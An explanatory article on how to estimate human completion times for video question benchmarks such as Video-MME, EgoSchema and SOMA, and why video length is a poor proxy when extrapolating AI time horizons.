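# Estimating human completion time for video benchmarks and extrapolating AI time horizons

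## Video benchmarks, human completion time and the time horizon

A time horizon expresses an AI model's ability as a length of human working time. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a competent person an hour. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, introduced the measure for software work in 2025. It is appealing partly because it puts models of very different strength on one scale that a layman can read. Researchers have tried to extend it to other kinds of work, including benchmarks in which a model answers questions about videos. To do so, they need to know how long a person takes to answer each question, but few video benchmarks record this. The most readily available figure is the video's running time, which is not the same as the time a person needs to answer.

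### How a video benchmark works

A video question benchmark consists of videos, questions about them and an answer key. The model receives a video, usually as a series of still frames, together with a question, and its score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. *Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark of this kind, contains 900 YouTube videos that range from 11 seconds to one hour and total 254 hours. They cover six broad domains, including sport, film and television, and general knowledge. Annotators watched each video in full and wrote three questions about it, and a second annotator checked every question. This produced 2,700 questions with four options each, so the chance level, or the accuracy expected from random guessing, is 25%. Some questions can be answered from a single moment of the video, while others require the model to connect moments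 far apart. For example, to work out what caused a man's injury in one video, the model has to connect the injury at 3 minutes 35 seconds with his reappearance at 27 minutes 30 seconds.

Fu and colleagues divided the videos by length into three groups of 300 and tested every model with and without subtitles, which they had for 744 of the videos. The two strongest models they tested scored as follows.

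| Length split | Video length | Mean length | GPT-4o, without / with subtitles | Gemini 1.5 Pro, without / with subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | under 2 min | 1.3 min | 80.0% / 82.8% | 81.7% / 84.5% |
| Medium | 4–15 min | 8.6 min | 70.3% / 76.6% | 74.3% / 81.0% |
| Long | 30–60 min | 41.1 min | 65.3% / 72.1% | 67.4% / 77.4% |
| All | 11 s to 1 hour | 17.0 min | 71.9% / 77.2% | 75.0% / 81.3% |

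Both models do worse on longer videos, and subtitles reduce the drop. Videos in the long split are on average 30 times as long as those in the short split, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 14.3 points lower on them without subtitles and 7.1 points lower with subtitles. These scores are from 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro's successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 85.2% on the benchmark, according to Google's *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5*.

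The table has a column for the length of the videos and none for the time a person needs to answer.

### What the horizon measures

For a video benchmark, human completion time is the working time a person needs to answer a question correctly under stated viewing conditions. The definition includes the conditions because they can change the time even when the video and question stay the same. For example, if a question asks for the final score of an hour-long football match, someone who has to watch from the beginning needs an hour, while someone who may jump to the last minute needs about a minute.

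A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which a fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation's page of current measurements, explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty by the time it takes a person, not the time the model spends working, and that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

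The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take about a second, and the longest take 30 hours. The researchers then timed people doing the tasks. Contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average did most of the longer ones. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents while METR recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. For tasks that take a few seconds, METR's own staff used a purpose-built web application, because the ordinary set-up added seconds or tens of seconds of overhead. The researchers collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours,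 but still had to estimate the times for 21 tasks.

Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts at each task. This averages the logarithms of the times, so one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. They excluded failed attempts because many people had failed for reasons that would not apply to a model, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early and moving on to something easier. Excluding failures biases the estimates towards short times, since the people who would have needed longest tend to be among those who gave up. They expect this bias to be worst on the long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

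Next they ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. Here the curve starts near certain success for very short tasks and falls towards certain failure for very long ones, with each doubling of the human time counting as an equal step. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the curve's slope measures how quickly success falls as tasks lengthen. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Over the whole period, the horizon of the leading models doubled roughly every seven months.

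Two features of the study made this work, and a video benchmark may lack both. First, models' average success rate fell steadily as human completion time rose, and a linear fit on the logarithm of that time explained 83% of the variation. Second, some tasks took people much longer than the horizons being measured, so o3's curve crossed 50% within the range of tasks that people and models had attempted. This second advantage shrinks as models improve, even for software, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

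METR's idea of a long task is also awkward to apply to video. METR does not count searching ten million words for a few hidden details as a long task, because many people could split up the text and search in parallel. Similarly, sixty people could look for one detail in an hour of footage by watching a minute each. A question that requires someone to follow a plot from beginning to end can't easily be divided this way. Video-MME contains both kinds of question.

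### The 5,000-minute horizon

In 2025 Thomas Kwa, the software study's first author, posted a preliminary chart comparing METR's software trend with benchmarks from other domains. These included competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, Tesla's self-driving software, operating a computer through its screen, and Video-MME. He showed a horizon of about 5,000 minutes (83 hours, or two working weeks) for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Video-MME. He put the software horizon at that time at about an hour and a half.

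Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had given feedback on drafts of the software paper, replied that he was sceptical or confused. The longest videos in the benchmark last an hour, so no question in it could have taken anyone 83 hours. He supposed that Kwa had started from the model's accuracy of about 85% and worked out how much longer the tasks would have to be before accuracy fell to 50%. That would mean multiplying the length of the long videos by between 80 and 160, which Greenblatt called dubious. If human time equals video length, a 5,000-minute task is an 83-hour video. Google says Gemini 2.5 Pro can process about six hours of video at its low-resolution setting, so the model could not have been shown such a task in one piece.

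Greenblatt also objected to the estimate of human completion time. Judging by the size of the horizon, he guessed that Kwa had counted an hour-long video as an hour of human work. But people can skip through a video to the likely place, play it at two or three times normal speed, or skim a transcript. Greenblatt guessed that a well-practised person would need 5 to 10 minutes to answer a question about an hour-long video, and said he would not be surprised if it took much less.

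Greenblatt timed nobody, so his range is a guess, but the benchmark paper allows a rough check. For a sample of the videos, Fu and colleagues had annotators mark the shortest set of segments that would convince a viewer of the right answer. In the long split, where videos averaged 40 minutes, the median total length of these segments (the evidence length) was 891 seconds, or nearly 15 minutes. A person who knew exactly where to look could watch that much in about seven and a half minutes at double speed. Greenblatt's range is therefore believable for someone who watches at high speed and finds the relevant parts quickly, or who can take the answer from a transcript, but it looks optimistic for someone who plays the relevant parts at normal speed.

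Greenblatt's last, more fundamental point was that accuracy on Video-MME seemed to vary little with video length, which in his view disqualified length as a basis for a horizon on this benchmark. The horizon is the length at which the fitted curve has fallen from 85% to 50%. The data fix that length fairly well if accuracy falls steeply as tasks lengthen. If accuracy hardly falls, the curve is almost level and reaches 50% only at a much greater length, which a change of a point or two in one split can shift considerably. The 2024 scores only partly support his objection. With subtitles, accuracy fell by 7 points, a small change for a thirtyfold increase in length, but the 14-point loss without subtitles is not negligible.

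Kwa replied that a unit conversion error had made the horizon 60 times too high, and that it should have been 80 minutes. He corrected the chart and agreed with everything else Greenblatt had said. He had already looked at one question about a long video and thought it could be answered in a few minutes with a searchable transcript. For the next version, he planned to use the models' scores without subtitles and to time himself under the same restriction, which would give a rough ratio between human time and video length. He also considered separating the domains where difficulty rises with human time from those where it does not. When METR published the finished comparison, it left video out of the main results.

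The corrected horizon of 80 minutes is in one way more misleading than the original figure of two weeks of human work, because it looks plausible for a 2025 model. It put video close to software, mathematics and science questions on Kwa's chart, and he remarked that these domains had roughly similar horizons, while computer use had a horizon about 100 times shorter. Yet 80 minutes is still longer than any video in the benchmark and about twice the mean length of the long split. It also assumes that people watch everything at normal speed. If they need only 5 to 10 minutes per hour of video, and the same proportion holds for shorter clips, then the human time estimates are 6 to 12 times too long and the horizon falls to between 7 and 13 minutes, with no change in the model's answers.

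### Time, difficulty and extrapolation

This exchange mixes three questions that need different evidence: how long people take to answer benchmark questions, whether that time predicts which ones models get wrong, and how far a fitted curve can be extended past the videos tested.

Human completion times have to be measured by timing people, and the result depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of a piece of software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues, and the models' success rates agreed better with the contractors' times. The way human times are handled in the calculation matters less, but in a January 2026 note for METR on the limits of the method, Kwa wrote that different conventions could shift a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. Errors in human times may have little effect on the trend if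 they are proportionally the same at every video length. For example, if people always need a tenth of the running time, using the running time as the estimate makes every model's horizon ten times too long but doesn't change the growth rate between models. However, people probably watch a one-minute clip from start to finish and search an hour-long one, in which case the error grows with length and distorts the growth rate too.

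Even perfect human completion times would be useless for estimating a time horizon if they did not predict which tasks models find hard. Kwa's note gives an example from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should be a decent stand-in for the hours it takes, and a model's success rate. Kwa writes that he still does not know why. There is a similar reason for caution with video, because questions can be made much harder without making the videos longer. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) describes existing video benchmarks as increasingly saturated and introduces a much harder successor to Video-MME, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.4 and human experts scored 90.7. Its videos average 10.4 minutes, compared with 17 in the original. The two benchmarks' scores are not comparable, since the new one has eight options per question and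 gives full credit only for getting a whole group of related questions right. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay about METR's measure, goes further and questions whether difficulties as different as digging a canal by hand and talking a head of state out of a war can sensibly be measured in a common unit of time.

Even with good human times and a real slope, extending the curve would be difficult because Video-MME stops at one hour and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too accurate on it. The model scored 85.2% overall, and the short, medium and long splits contain 900 questions each. Even if it had answered every question about short and medium videos correctly, it would have needed to get more than 55% of the questions about long videos right to reach that score. Its average on the longest videos in the benchmark was therefore above the 50% mark that defines the horizon.

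## Timing people as they answer questions about videos

Greenblatt guessed that a well-practised person would need 5 to 10 minutes to answer a question about an hour-long video. In 2024, people who took a test on hour-long videos averaged 8.5 minutes per question and got almost everything right. That average is within Greenblatt's range, but each person answered 27 questions, probably with several about the same video. The average would be much the same if they had spent an hour watching each video and then answered from memory.

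The time measured for people on a video benchmark depends on several choices about how they are tested. They may read the question before or after the video. They may have free viewing, where they can seek, replay and change the playback speed, or they may have to watch once from start to finish. There may be a time limit. The people may be specialists or crowd workers, and their pay may reward speed, accuracy or hours worked. They may answer one question about a video or ten. Benchmark developers usually test people to show how far models fall short of them, so they report human accuracy and often leave out the time.

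### Several questions about one video

The 8.5 minutes come from 1h-walk VQA, a small benchmark that *Perception Test 2024* (Heyward, Carreira et al., 2024) introduced as part of a competition for video models. It has 70 five-option questions on ten YouTube videos that people filmed while walking through cities. Each video lasts an hour or more and has no narration that could give away the answers. Raters watched the videos and proposed questions, and the researchers kept those that could not be answered from a single frame or a very short clip. For the human baseline, ten people answered each question, and each person received a batch of 27. A batch took 3 hours 50 minutes on average, or about 8.5 minutes per question, and accuracy was 99.64%. The best competition entry scored 44.07%.

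The ten videos have 70 questions, or seven each, so a batch of 27 could cover about four videos. If it did, the videos would last about four hours, close to the 3 hours 50 minutes that people took, which would suggest that they watched each video about once and did little further searching. But if the organisers drew each batch at random from the 70 questions, it would have included nearly all ten videos, and people would have had to skip or speed up footage to get through ten hours of it in less than four. Heyward and colleagues do not state how they assigned the questions or whether people could seek. They must also have calculated accuracy as something other than the simple share of correct answers, because ten answers to each of 70 questions make 700, and 99.64% of 700 is 697.5, which is not a whole number.

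Near-perfect accuracy suggests that people saw most of the footage, though they may have played it fast, because some questions cover the whole video. One asks how many dogs the walker met, and another how many times the walker passed an H&M shop. Nobody can be sure of such a count without going through the full hour. Other questions need only part of the video. One asks for the value at which a traffic-light counter started around minute 47, which someone allowed to skip ahead could answer in a minute or so. Another asks how many moving trams appear in the first six minutes.

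The difference matters because the first question about a video and the later ones then have different costs. Suppose that watching a video takes a time V and that answering each question takes a further time s. Then k questions about the video take V + ks in total. The first costs V + s and each later one costs s, while the average is V/k + s. Very different values of V and s are compatible with a batch of 230 minutes:

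| Assumption about the batch | First question about a video | Each later question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four videos, each watched once at normal speed | about 60 min | almost nothing | 8.5 min |
| Four videos, each watched once at 1.25 times normal speed | about 50 min | 1.4 min | 8.5 min |
| A separate search for every question, with no help from earlier viewing | 8.5 min | 8.5 min | 8.5 min |

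The time a person takes on their first question about a video is usually the right one to use for a time horizon. A typical benchmark gives the model the video and one question, with no memory of earlier questions, so the comparable person is someone who has never seen the video. A person answering their seventh question about the same video is more like the software maintainers in METR's study, who already knew the code and finished the same jobs several times faster than contractors.

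Video-MME has three questions per video, so people given all three together in a timing study could watch the video once and answer the later questions faster. Suppose they watch each video at normal speed and then need half a minute per question. In the long split, where videos average 41.1 minutes, the first question would take 41.6 minutes, but the average over all three would be 14.2. In the short split, the first would take 1.8 minutes and the average would be 0.9. Questions about long videos would therefore take 23 times as long as those about short videos if only the first question counted, but 15 times as long if all three were averaged. Sharing videos would make the times too short and reduce the ratio between long and short ones, so the same fall in accuracy would seem to happen over fewer doublings of human time.

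The gap becomes enormous when the footage runs to many hours. *EgoMonth* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 301 hours of first-person video from 20 people, who recorded parts of their daily lives over 20 to 120 days. Three trained annotators who had not written the questions watched the full videos and then answered all 1,443 questions, with unlimited time and permission to rewatch anything. They got 95.1% right. Chen and colleagues report the annotators' accuracy and agreement but not how long they worked. Watching everything once at normal speed would take 12.5 minutes per question. But one participant's recordings last 15 hours on average and come with about 72 questions, so a newcomer who had to watch them all before answering would need 15 hours for the first question. Someone who already knew which clip to open might need less than half an hour, since clips average 24.5 minutes.

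### Time limits and the order of video and question

Three-minute clips are short enough for researchers to test the viewing conditions directly. Mangalam, Akshkulakov and Malik (2023) did this in *EgoSchema*, on a benchmark of more than 5,000 five-option questions about first-person clips of that length. The questions are broad, for example about the overall behaviour of the camera wearer and another man.

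| Condition | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| At most one minute | 67.0% |
| At most three minutes | 68.0% |
| Video reduced to one frame per second, or 180 frames | 67.2% |
| No constraint | 75.0% |
| Video first, then the question, with no rewatching | 76.2% |

The one-minute result is the most useful for estimating human completion time. People answered two thirds of the questions about a three-minute video correctly within that limit, though some of those answers will have been lucky guesses. If people picked evenly among the five options whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 59% of the answers. That is still more than half, so the median time was below one minute. It could be well below, because people may have finished before the limit.

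Oddly, two extra minutes added only one point, while removing the limit added seven more. This may be partly because three minutes is just enough to play the clip at normal speed, so people still had to hurry or skip to have time to read the question and five sentence-long options. Chance may explain the rest. Mangalam and colleagues tested the unconstrained condition on nine hours of video and the others on five hours each, or about 100 clips. With about one question per clip, the standard error on a score of 67% is nearly five points, so the one-point differences in the table mean very little and the seven-point gap is suggestive at best.

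For the same reason, the results can't show that seeing the video before the question helps. Mangalam and colleagues suggest that people concentrate better on a video when they don't have a text in mind, which is possible, but the advantage is only 1.2 points. Still, people who read the question first and could rewatch the clip did no better than people who saw it once and had to rely on memory.

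Three-minute clips like these would be a poor guide to how much question order matters for an hour-long video. These questions were selected to depend on a large part of the clip (the median evidence length is about 100 seconds out of 180), so a viewer who knows the question in advance still can't skip much. People can also remember most of a three-minute clip. If the question asks for the final score of an hour-long football match, a viewer who knows the question in advance can skip to the end. Anyone who sees the question afterwards has to watch the full hour, and may have forgotten a detail that seemed unimportant. Question order should therefore matter most for long videos with narrow questions, and Video-MME has many of those.

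With a time limit, a study measures accuracy, as this experiment does, instead of how long people take to feel sure enough to stop. Testing the same questions under several limits would show how accuracy rises with time, which would be more informative than a single average. Two limits, one minute and three minutes, are too few to determine when the typical person finishes.

### Short clips that take minutes to judge

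*SOMA* (Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark about body movement in first-person video. People took longer to answer its questions than the videos last, unlike in the examples so far. The clips average 35.6 seconds, and the questions are about details such as which hand did something, how often a movement was repeated, or what the person did after opening a refrigerator for the second time. Five paid evaluators who had not helped build the benchmark each answered all 1,632 questions, with four options per question and no time limit. They took 89, 90, 94, 95 and 97 hours. The average was 93 hours, or 205 seconds (3.4 minutes) per question, which is nearly six times the average clip length.

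Shared videos explain little here, because the 1,632 questions use 1,611 different clips. Replaying probably explains a good deal, since someone counting repetitions may have to watch a clip several times, and the wearer's own body is often out of view. For those cases, Tashkovska and colleagues told the evaluators to use indirect signs such as camera motion. Reading four options and comparing them with the clip also takes time, which can easily exceed the time spent watching a 36-second clip.

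The evaluators also had less reason to hurry than METR's contractors, because they were paid for their time rather than their speed. Their total of more than two working weeks may well include pauses and loading times. So 3.4 minutes is better read as the time careful people take at their own pace than as the time they need.

Some of that time could not have helped people find the right answer. The evaluators averaged 68.5% and the best model 50.0%, but on questions about what the person would do next, the best model scored 10 points higher than the evaluators. The clip ends before the action in question, so replaying it doesn't reveal the answer. People may spend minutes on such a question, but that time reflects their hesitation more than the work the question requires.

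Comparing SOMA with 1h-walk VQA gives a rough idea of how much video length can differ from human time. The walks are about 100 times as long as SOMA's clips, but the average time per question is only two and a half times as long, at 8.5 minutes compared with 3.4. Using video length as human time would underestimate the time per question almost sixfold for SOMA and overestimate it sevenfold for the walks. If the first question about a walk took 50 minutes, the increase over SOMA would be about fifteenfold, still far less than a hundredfold. The two tests used different people, rules and questions, so their results don't justify a conversion formula, but they do support the suspicion that the error from using video length changes with length.

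### Human baselines without times

Other recent benchmarks have human baselines that could have provided completion times if the answers had been timed. For *EgoTools*, Tian, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 questions about how people use tools, each with eight options. Five evaluators who had written none of the questions each answered all 1,000 over several sessions, and could seek and replay the videos freely. Their 5,000 answers were 83.2% accurate, compared with 66.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, but the paper gives no time per question.

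The length of the footage can't stand in for the missing times. Each question refers to a stretch of 4.19 minutes on average, so playing every stretch once would take 70 hours, but the questions come from only 40.34 hours of video. Many of the stretches must therefore overlap, even though Tian and colleagues limited the overlap, and evaluators would have already seen some of the scenes in earlier questions. The shared-video problem can occur even when each question has its own clip.

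Free viewing also makes people harder to compare with models. The EgoTools evaluators could examine any moment as often as they liked, while most of the models received 64 frames. *VideoMemBench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that difference by showing people the same 128 timestamped still frames as the models, without the video. The benchmark consists of 326 conversations about videos, with an average of 7.6 questions each, and later questions refer back to earlier ones. Two of the twenty annotators worked independently on each conversation. The annotators scored 86.1% on the benchmark's overall measure, and the best model scored 45.7%.

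Equal inputs make the comparison of accuracy fairer, but they would ruin a measurement of human completion time. A person has 128 pictures to look through whether the video lasts ten minutes or ten hours. For the longest video in the benchmark, which runs for 23.47 hours, that is one frame for every 11 minutes. The time would reflect how long it takes to search the pictures and would hardly depend on the video's length. Such times may exist, because the annotators used a version of the web interface that recorded how long experts spent on each question when checking the conversations. Hu and colleagues publish only accuracies, and even if they released the times, most would be for people who had already answered earlier questions about the same frames.

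None of these tests compares specialists with ordinary viewers, although METR's experience suggests that the choice of people can change times several-fold. For video, skill can mean knowledge of the subject or practice with the test itself. EgoTools includes laboratory procedures, and its developers had people with relevant expertise write the questions about them. A layman might replay a pipetting step repeatedly without knowing what to look for. After a thousand SOMA questions of the same twelve types, an evaluator knows which details matter and how the wrong options tend to look. That evaluator is closer to Greenblatt's well-practised viewer than a crowd worker answering a first question, but may also be tired. A study could check for the effects of practice and fatigue by recording the order of the questions and comparing early times with late ones.

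### From individual attempts to a single time

A study that times several people on each question has to combine their times into one. METR uses the geometric mean. The choice of mean matters for video because people can search in such different ways. If nine people find the relevant scene in five minutes and the tenth watches the whole hour, the arithmetic mean is 10.5 minutes and the geometric mean is 6.4. The geometric mean is closer to what a typical person did, but the arithmetic mean is the right figure for someone paying all ten.

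The more people's times vary, the further the arithmetic mean rises above the geometric mean. If the logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the arithmetic mean is larger by a factor of exp(σ²/2). On METR's software tasks, using arithmetic means would have raised the average times by about 25%. This implies a σ of 0.67, so people commonly differ from the typical time by a factor of about two. If luck in finding the right scene made them differ by a factor of 2.7, the arithmetic mean would be 65% higher than the geometric mean.

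The published video timings don't allow this choice. The 8.5 minutes for 1h-walk VQA and the 3.4 minutes for SOMA are total times divided by the number of questions, so they are arithmetic means, and the geometric means must be lower. They also average over different questions, whereas METR averages over different people doing the same task. Averaging over questions is a more serious limitation, because a horizon curve needs a separate time for every task. SOMA's single average places all 1,632 questions at 3.4 minutes, which makes it impossible to estimate a slope.

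Researchers must also decide whether to count the time people spend on failed attempts. METR left these times out for its software tasks, where failure often meant that someone gave up. But people who fail a multiple-choice question have usually chosen a wrong option without realising it. Leaving out their times biases the estimate towards people who found the question easy. Survival analysis, a statistical method, can instead treat a failed ten-minute attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than ten minutes. This makes sense for people who ran out of time, but much less for people who stopped because they thought they were right.

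METR also has a simpler correction, dividing the mean time by the success rate. If each attempt takes a time m on average and succeeds with probability p, a person who keeps trying until they succeed needs 1/p attempts on average, for a mean total time of m/p. In the one-minute condition of EgoSchema, m is at most 60 seconds and p is 0.67, so the corrected time is at most 60/0.67, or about 90 seconds.

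This calculation assumes that people learn when they are wrong and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. Under those assumptions, people given three independent one-minute attempts at each EgoSchema question would reach 96%, but the people who had three minutes scored 68%. Nobody told them to try again, and the questions that people get wrong in the first minute are likely to be the harder ones. Some questions may also have a faulty answer key, in which case more attempts would not help. Few studies of human performance check for this, but Tian and colleagues had two new annotators judge each of 250 questions. The annotators' answers agreed with the key 89.8% of the time, and 14 questions were ambiguous or had more than one plausible answer. The researchers reviewed all 14 and revised or replaced those that failed the review.

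A right answer may be a guess, so the correction can favor people who don't watch the video. Someone who picks one of five options at random after five seconds will be right 20% of the time, which gives a corrected time of 25 seconds. That is less time than anyone would need to read the question and watch a third of the clip at triple speed. One remedy is to divide by the share of answers people knew, rather than the share they got right. For the one-minute condition, the earlier estimate of 59% raises the limit from 90 seconds to 102. This works only if people who don't know the answer guess evenly among the options, but they can often rule out one or two.

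These corrections matter far more for hard questions than for easy ones. Dividing SOMA's 3.4 minutes by its 68.5% success rate gives 5.0 minutes, and allowing for guesses among four options raises that to 5.9. The 8.5 minutes for 1h-walk VQA barely change, because people made almost no mistakes. After correction, a question about a 36-second clip takes people more than half as long as one about an hour-long walk.

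## Estimating human time when nobody was timed

None of the video studies above publishes a time for each question, so placing an existing video benchmark on a time-horizon chart requires either timing people on it or estimating their times from something else. The usual substitutes are the video's running time, the running time divided by a playback speed, the length of the relevant segments, and AI models' results on the same questions. Each leaves out part of the work a person does.

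### Video length and playback speed

Using video length as human time assumes that people play the video once at normal speed and answer as soon as it ends. The timings for SOMA and 1h-walk VQA showed that video length can overestimate or underestimate human time.

When a video is short, reading the question and its options can take a substantial part of the time a person needs to answer. *Neptune* (Nagrani, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 3,268 five-option questions about videos that average 2.5 minutes. The questions average 16 words and the options about 29 words each, so a person has to read roughly 160 words per question. At an assumed but ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, this takes about 40 seconds, more than a quarter of the average video's running time.

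The obvious correction for long videos is to divide the running time by a playback speed. At double speed, an hour of video takes 30 minutes. Some evidence suggests that people can follow simple events at that speed. In *Much Ado About Time*, Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016) asked crowd workers which of 157 household activities occurred in clips that averaged 30 seconds and played at double speed. A second check confirmed 81% to 86% of the activities workers reported, depending on how many questions they answered per viewing. But workers noticed only 45% to 56% of the activities already known to be in the clips. Sigurdsson and colleagues did not repeat the test at normal speed, so we don't know how many of the misses were due to the speed.

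People don't always want to watch at double speed, either. In *Dense-Captioning Events in Videos*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2017) had crowd workers describe the events in videos that averaged three minutes and mark when each event started and ended. Citing earlier research in which crowd workers did equally good work when they could view material faster, they set the player to double speed by default. Workers could change this to one, three or four times normal speed. The average speed they chose was 1.91 times normal, but the median was 1, so at least half of the choices were for normal speed, and the rest must have averaged at least 2.8 times normal.

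When preferred speeds vary this much, dividing the video's length by the average speed underestimates the average viewing time. An hour of video divided by 1.91 is 31 minutes. But if half the viewers take 60 minutes and the other half watch at 2.8 times normal speed and take 21, the average is about 41 minutes. The whole task took even longer, because workers also had to write and set timestamps. Krishna and colleagues report a median of 1.46 times the video's length and a mean of 2.88 times. These ratios don't apply directly to multiple-choice questions, which involve less writing, but they show that a task can take longer than the video even when people watch at high speed.

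The more serious fault of a playback multiplier is that it still counts a full pass through the video for every question. It shortens every time estimate by the same proportion, so it can't correct the error that arises if people watch short clips in full but search long ones.

Developers may also have records of how long annotators spent making the benchmark, but writing questions is different work from answering them. When Nagrani and colleagues had raters write questions and answers from scratch for a sample of videos, each question took 19 minutes on average. Checking and correcting questions that AI models had written took 10.3 minutes. Both are several times the length of the average video, because raters had to think of a good question or verify every option, which test takers don't have to do.

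### Evidence length

A question can come with an hour of video but depend on two seconds of it. Mangalam and colleagues introduced evidence length in EgoSchema to distinguish such questions from those that need a long stretch of footage. They define the evidence for an answer as the minimum set of subclips necessary and sufficient to convince a human verifier who hasn't watched the rest that the marked answer is correct. They call this set a certificate, a term from complexity theory for information that lets someone check an answer without having to find it.

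By convention, the minimum length is 0.1 seconds, because people can't mark very brief moments precisely, and two segments less than five seconds apart count as one. If a fact needs checking at several points in the video, the annotator judges how much to include. The verifier also knows any rules that apply to the whole dataset, which can greatly shorten the evidence. For example, suppose a ten-second clip shows someone skiing. If the verifier knows that each clip in the dataset belongs to exactly one class of action, a few frames of skiing are enough. Otherwise, the verifier would have to watch all ten seconds to make sure no other action occurs.

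The median evidence length of about 100 seconds for EgoSchema's three-minute clips comes from 100 randomly chosen questions. It is that high partly because annotators discarded every question with less than 30 seconds of evidence. Mangalam and colleagues also estimated evidence lengths for other datasets, 15 in all, and found them only weakly related to clip length. They intended this weak relationship, because their definition separates understanding the relevant part of a video from finding it.

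That separation makes evidence length, which excludes search time, a poor estimate of human completion time. The omission matters little in EgoSchema, because the evidence takes up more than half of the typical clip and is hard to miss. For the final score of the hour-long football match, the evidence may be one second of the scoreboard, but finding it may take a person much longer.

Evidence length can also overestimate the time people need. EgoSchema's test-takers knew more than half of the answers within a minute, although the median question has 100 seconds of evidence. They may have sped up the clips, or picked the most likely option well before they had seen enough to convince a verifier. So evidence length isn't a reliable minimum for human time.

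Nagrani and colleagues object that the measure leaves out the time and effort an annotator spends finding the right segments, requires expert annotators, and is subjective. They instead used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the verifier. For 129 questions from each of Neptune and EgoSchema, they gave the model the question, the options and a clip from the middle of the video. They then widened the clip and varied the frame rate until the model answered correctly, and used two further runs to check that the correct answer was not luck. On average, Gemini needed 21.2 seconds of video for Neptune and 9.1 seconds for EgoSchema.

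Nagrani and colleagues also calculated an effort score by dividing the largest number of frames that produced a wrong answer by the smallest number that produced a right one. The score averaged 0.47 for Neptune and 0.19 for EgoSchema, and they conclude that Neptune takes about two and a half times as much effort as EgoSchema.

This procedure needs no expert annotators and is easier to repeat, but it doesn't answer their own first objection. The clip always starts in the middle and grows outwards, so a one-second event near the end of a video requires a very long clip, even though a person might jump straight to it. Gemini also answered 51.5% of Neptune's questions correctly without seeing any video, so it can be right without the evidence. The 9.1 seconds for EgoSchema is about a tenth of what human verifiers needed. It probably reflects how little footage the model needs to pick the most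 likely option, and it is almost no help in estimating how long a person would take.

### Search, viewing and answering

A better estimate starts from what people do. They look for the relevant part of the video, watch it, and then read the options and choose. Human completion time is the sum of the three:

T = cL/s + E/v + A

Here L is the video length, c is the share of the video the person scans before finding the evidence, and s is the scanning speed. E is the evidence length, v is the speed at which the person watches it, and A is the time for reading and answering. If c and s are both 1 and the other terms are zero, the formula gives the video length. If v is 1 and the first and last terms are zero, it gives the evidence length.

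The separation of viewing and answering has some experimental support. Sigurdsson and colleagues varied the number of yes-or-no questions per clip, Q, and found that the time in seconds followed the line

T = 14.1 + 1.15Q

The 14.1 seconds are close to the 15 seconds it takes to play a 30-second clip at double speed, and each question adds a little over a second. A benchmark question with four or five options to read would add far more. The line includes no time for searching through the clip, because the instructions told workers to watch each clip fully.

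Yet workers seem to have ignored that instruction when they had only one question per viewing. Answering the study's 52 main questions one at a time took 8.61 minutes per clip, or 9.9 seconds per question. Watching a full clip at double speed takes 15 seconds, so many workers must have skipped ahead, sped up the clip further or stopped early. Sigurdsson and colleagues also noticed that workers seemed to hurry. If people take these shortcuts on a half-minute clip once they know what to look for, they will surely take them on an hour-long video.

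For a 60-minute video, the formula needs assumptions that nobody has measured. In this example, the person reads the question first, has free viewing, and can't search a transcript. To find a brief event, they scan at ten times normal speed. The event is equally likely to be anywhere, so on average they scan half the video, which takes three minutes. They then spend 30 seconds watching the scene at normal speed and 30 seconds reading the options and answering, for a total of four minutes. If the question is how often something happens in the whole video, they have to watch all of it, which takes 30 minutes at double speed, plus 30 seconds for answering.

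The same assumptions give times for two other cases and for a one-minute clip.

| Question | Search, 60-minute video | Viewing | Answering | Total | Total for a 1-minute clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief event, noticed on the first scan | 3 min | 0.5 min | 0.5 min | 4 min | 63 s |
| Brief event, missed once and found on the second scan | 9 min | 0.5 min | 0.5 min | 10 min | 69 s |
| Whether something ever happens, when it doesn't | 6 min | none | 0.5 min | 6.5 min | 36 s |
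| Count over the whole video at double speed | none | 30 min | 0.5 min | 30.5 min | 60 s |

The third row reflects Sigurdsson and colleagues' point that confirming something is absent from a video takes time in proportion to the video's length. An annotator can stop once they find an event, but they have to reach the end to confirm that it never occurs.

The scanning speed is the weakest assumption. At ten times normal speed, a person would easily notice a 20-second scene, which lasts two seconds, but could miss a one-second gesture, which lasts a tenth of a second. Scanning at five times normal speed would raise the total for a brief event from four minutes to seven. Missing the event once would add even more time, because the person has to finish the first scan before starting again.

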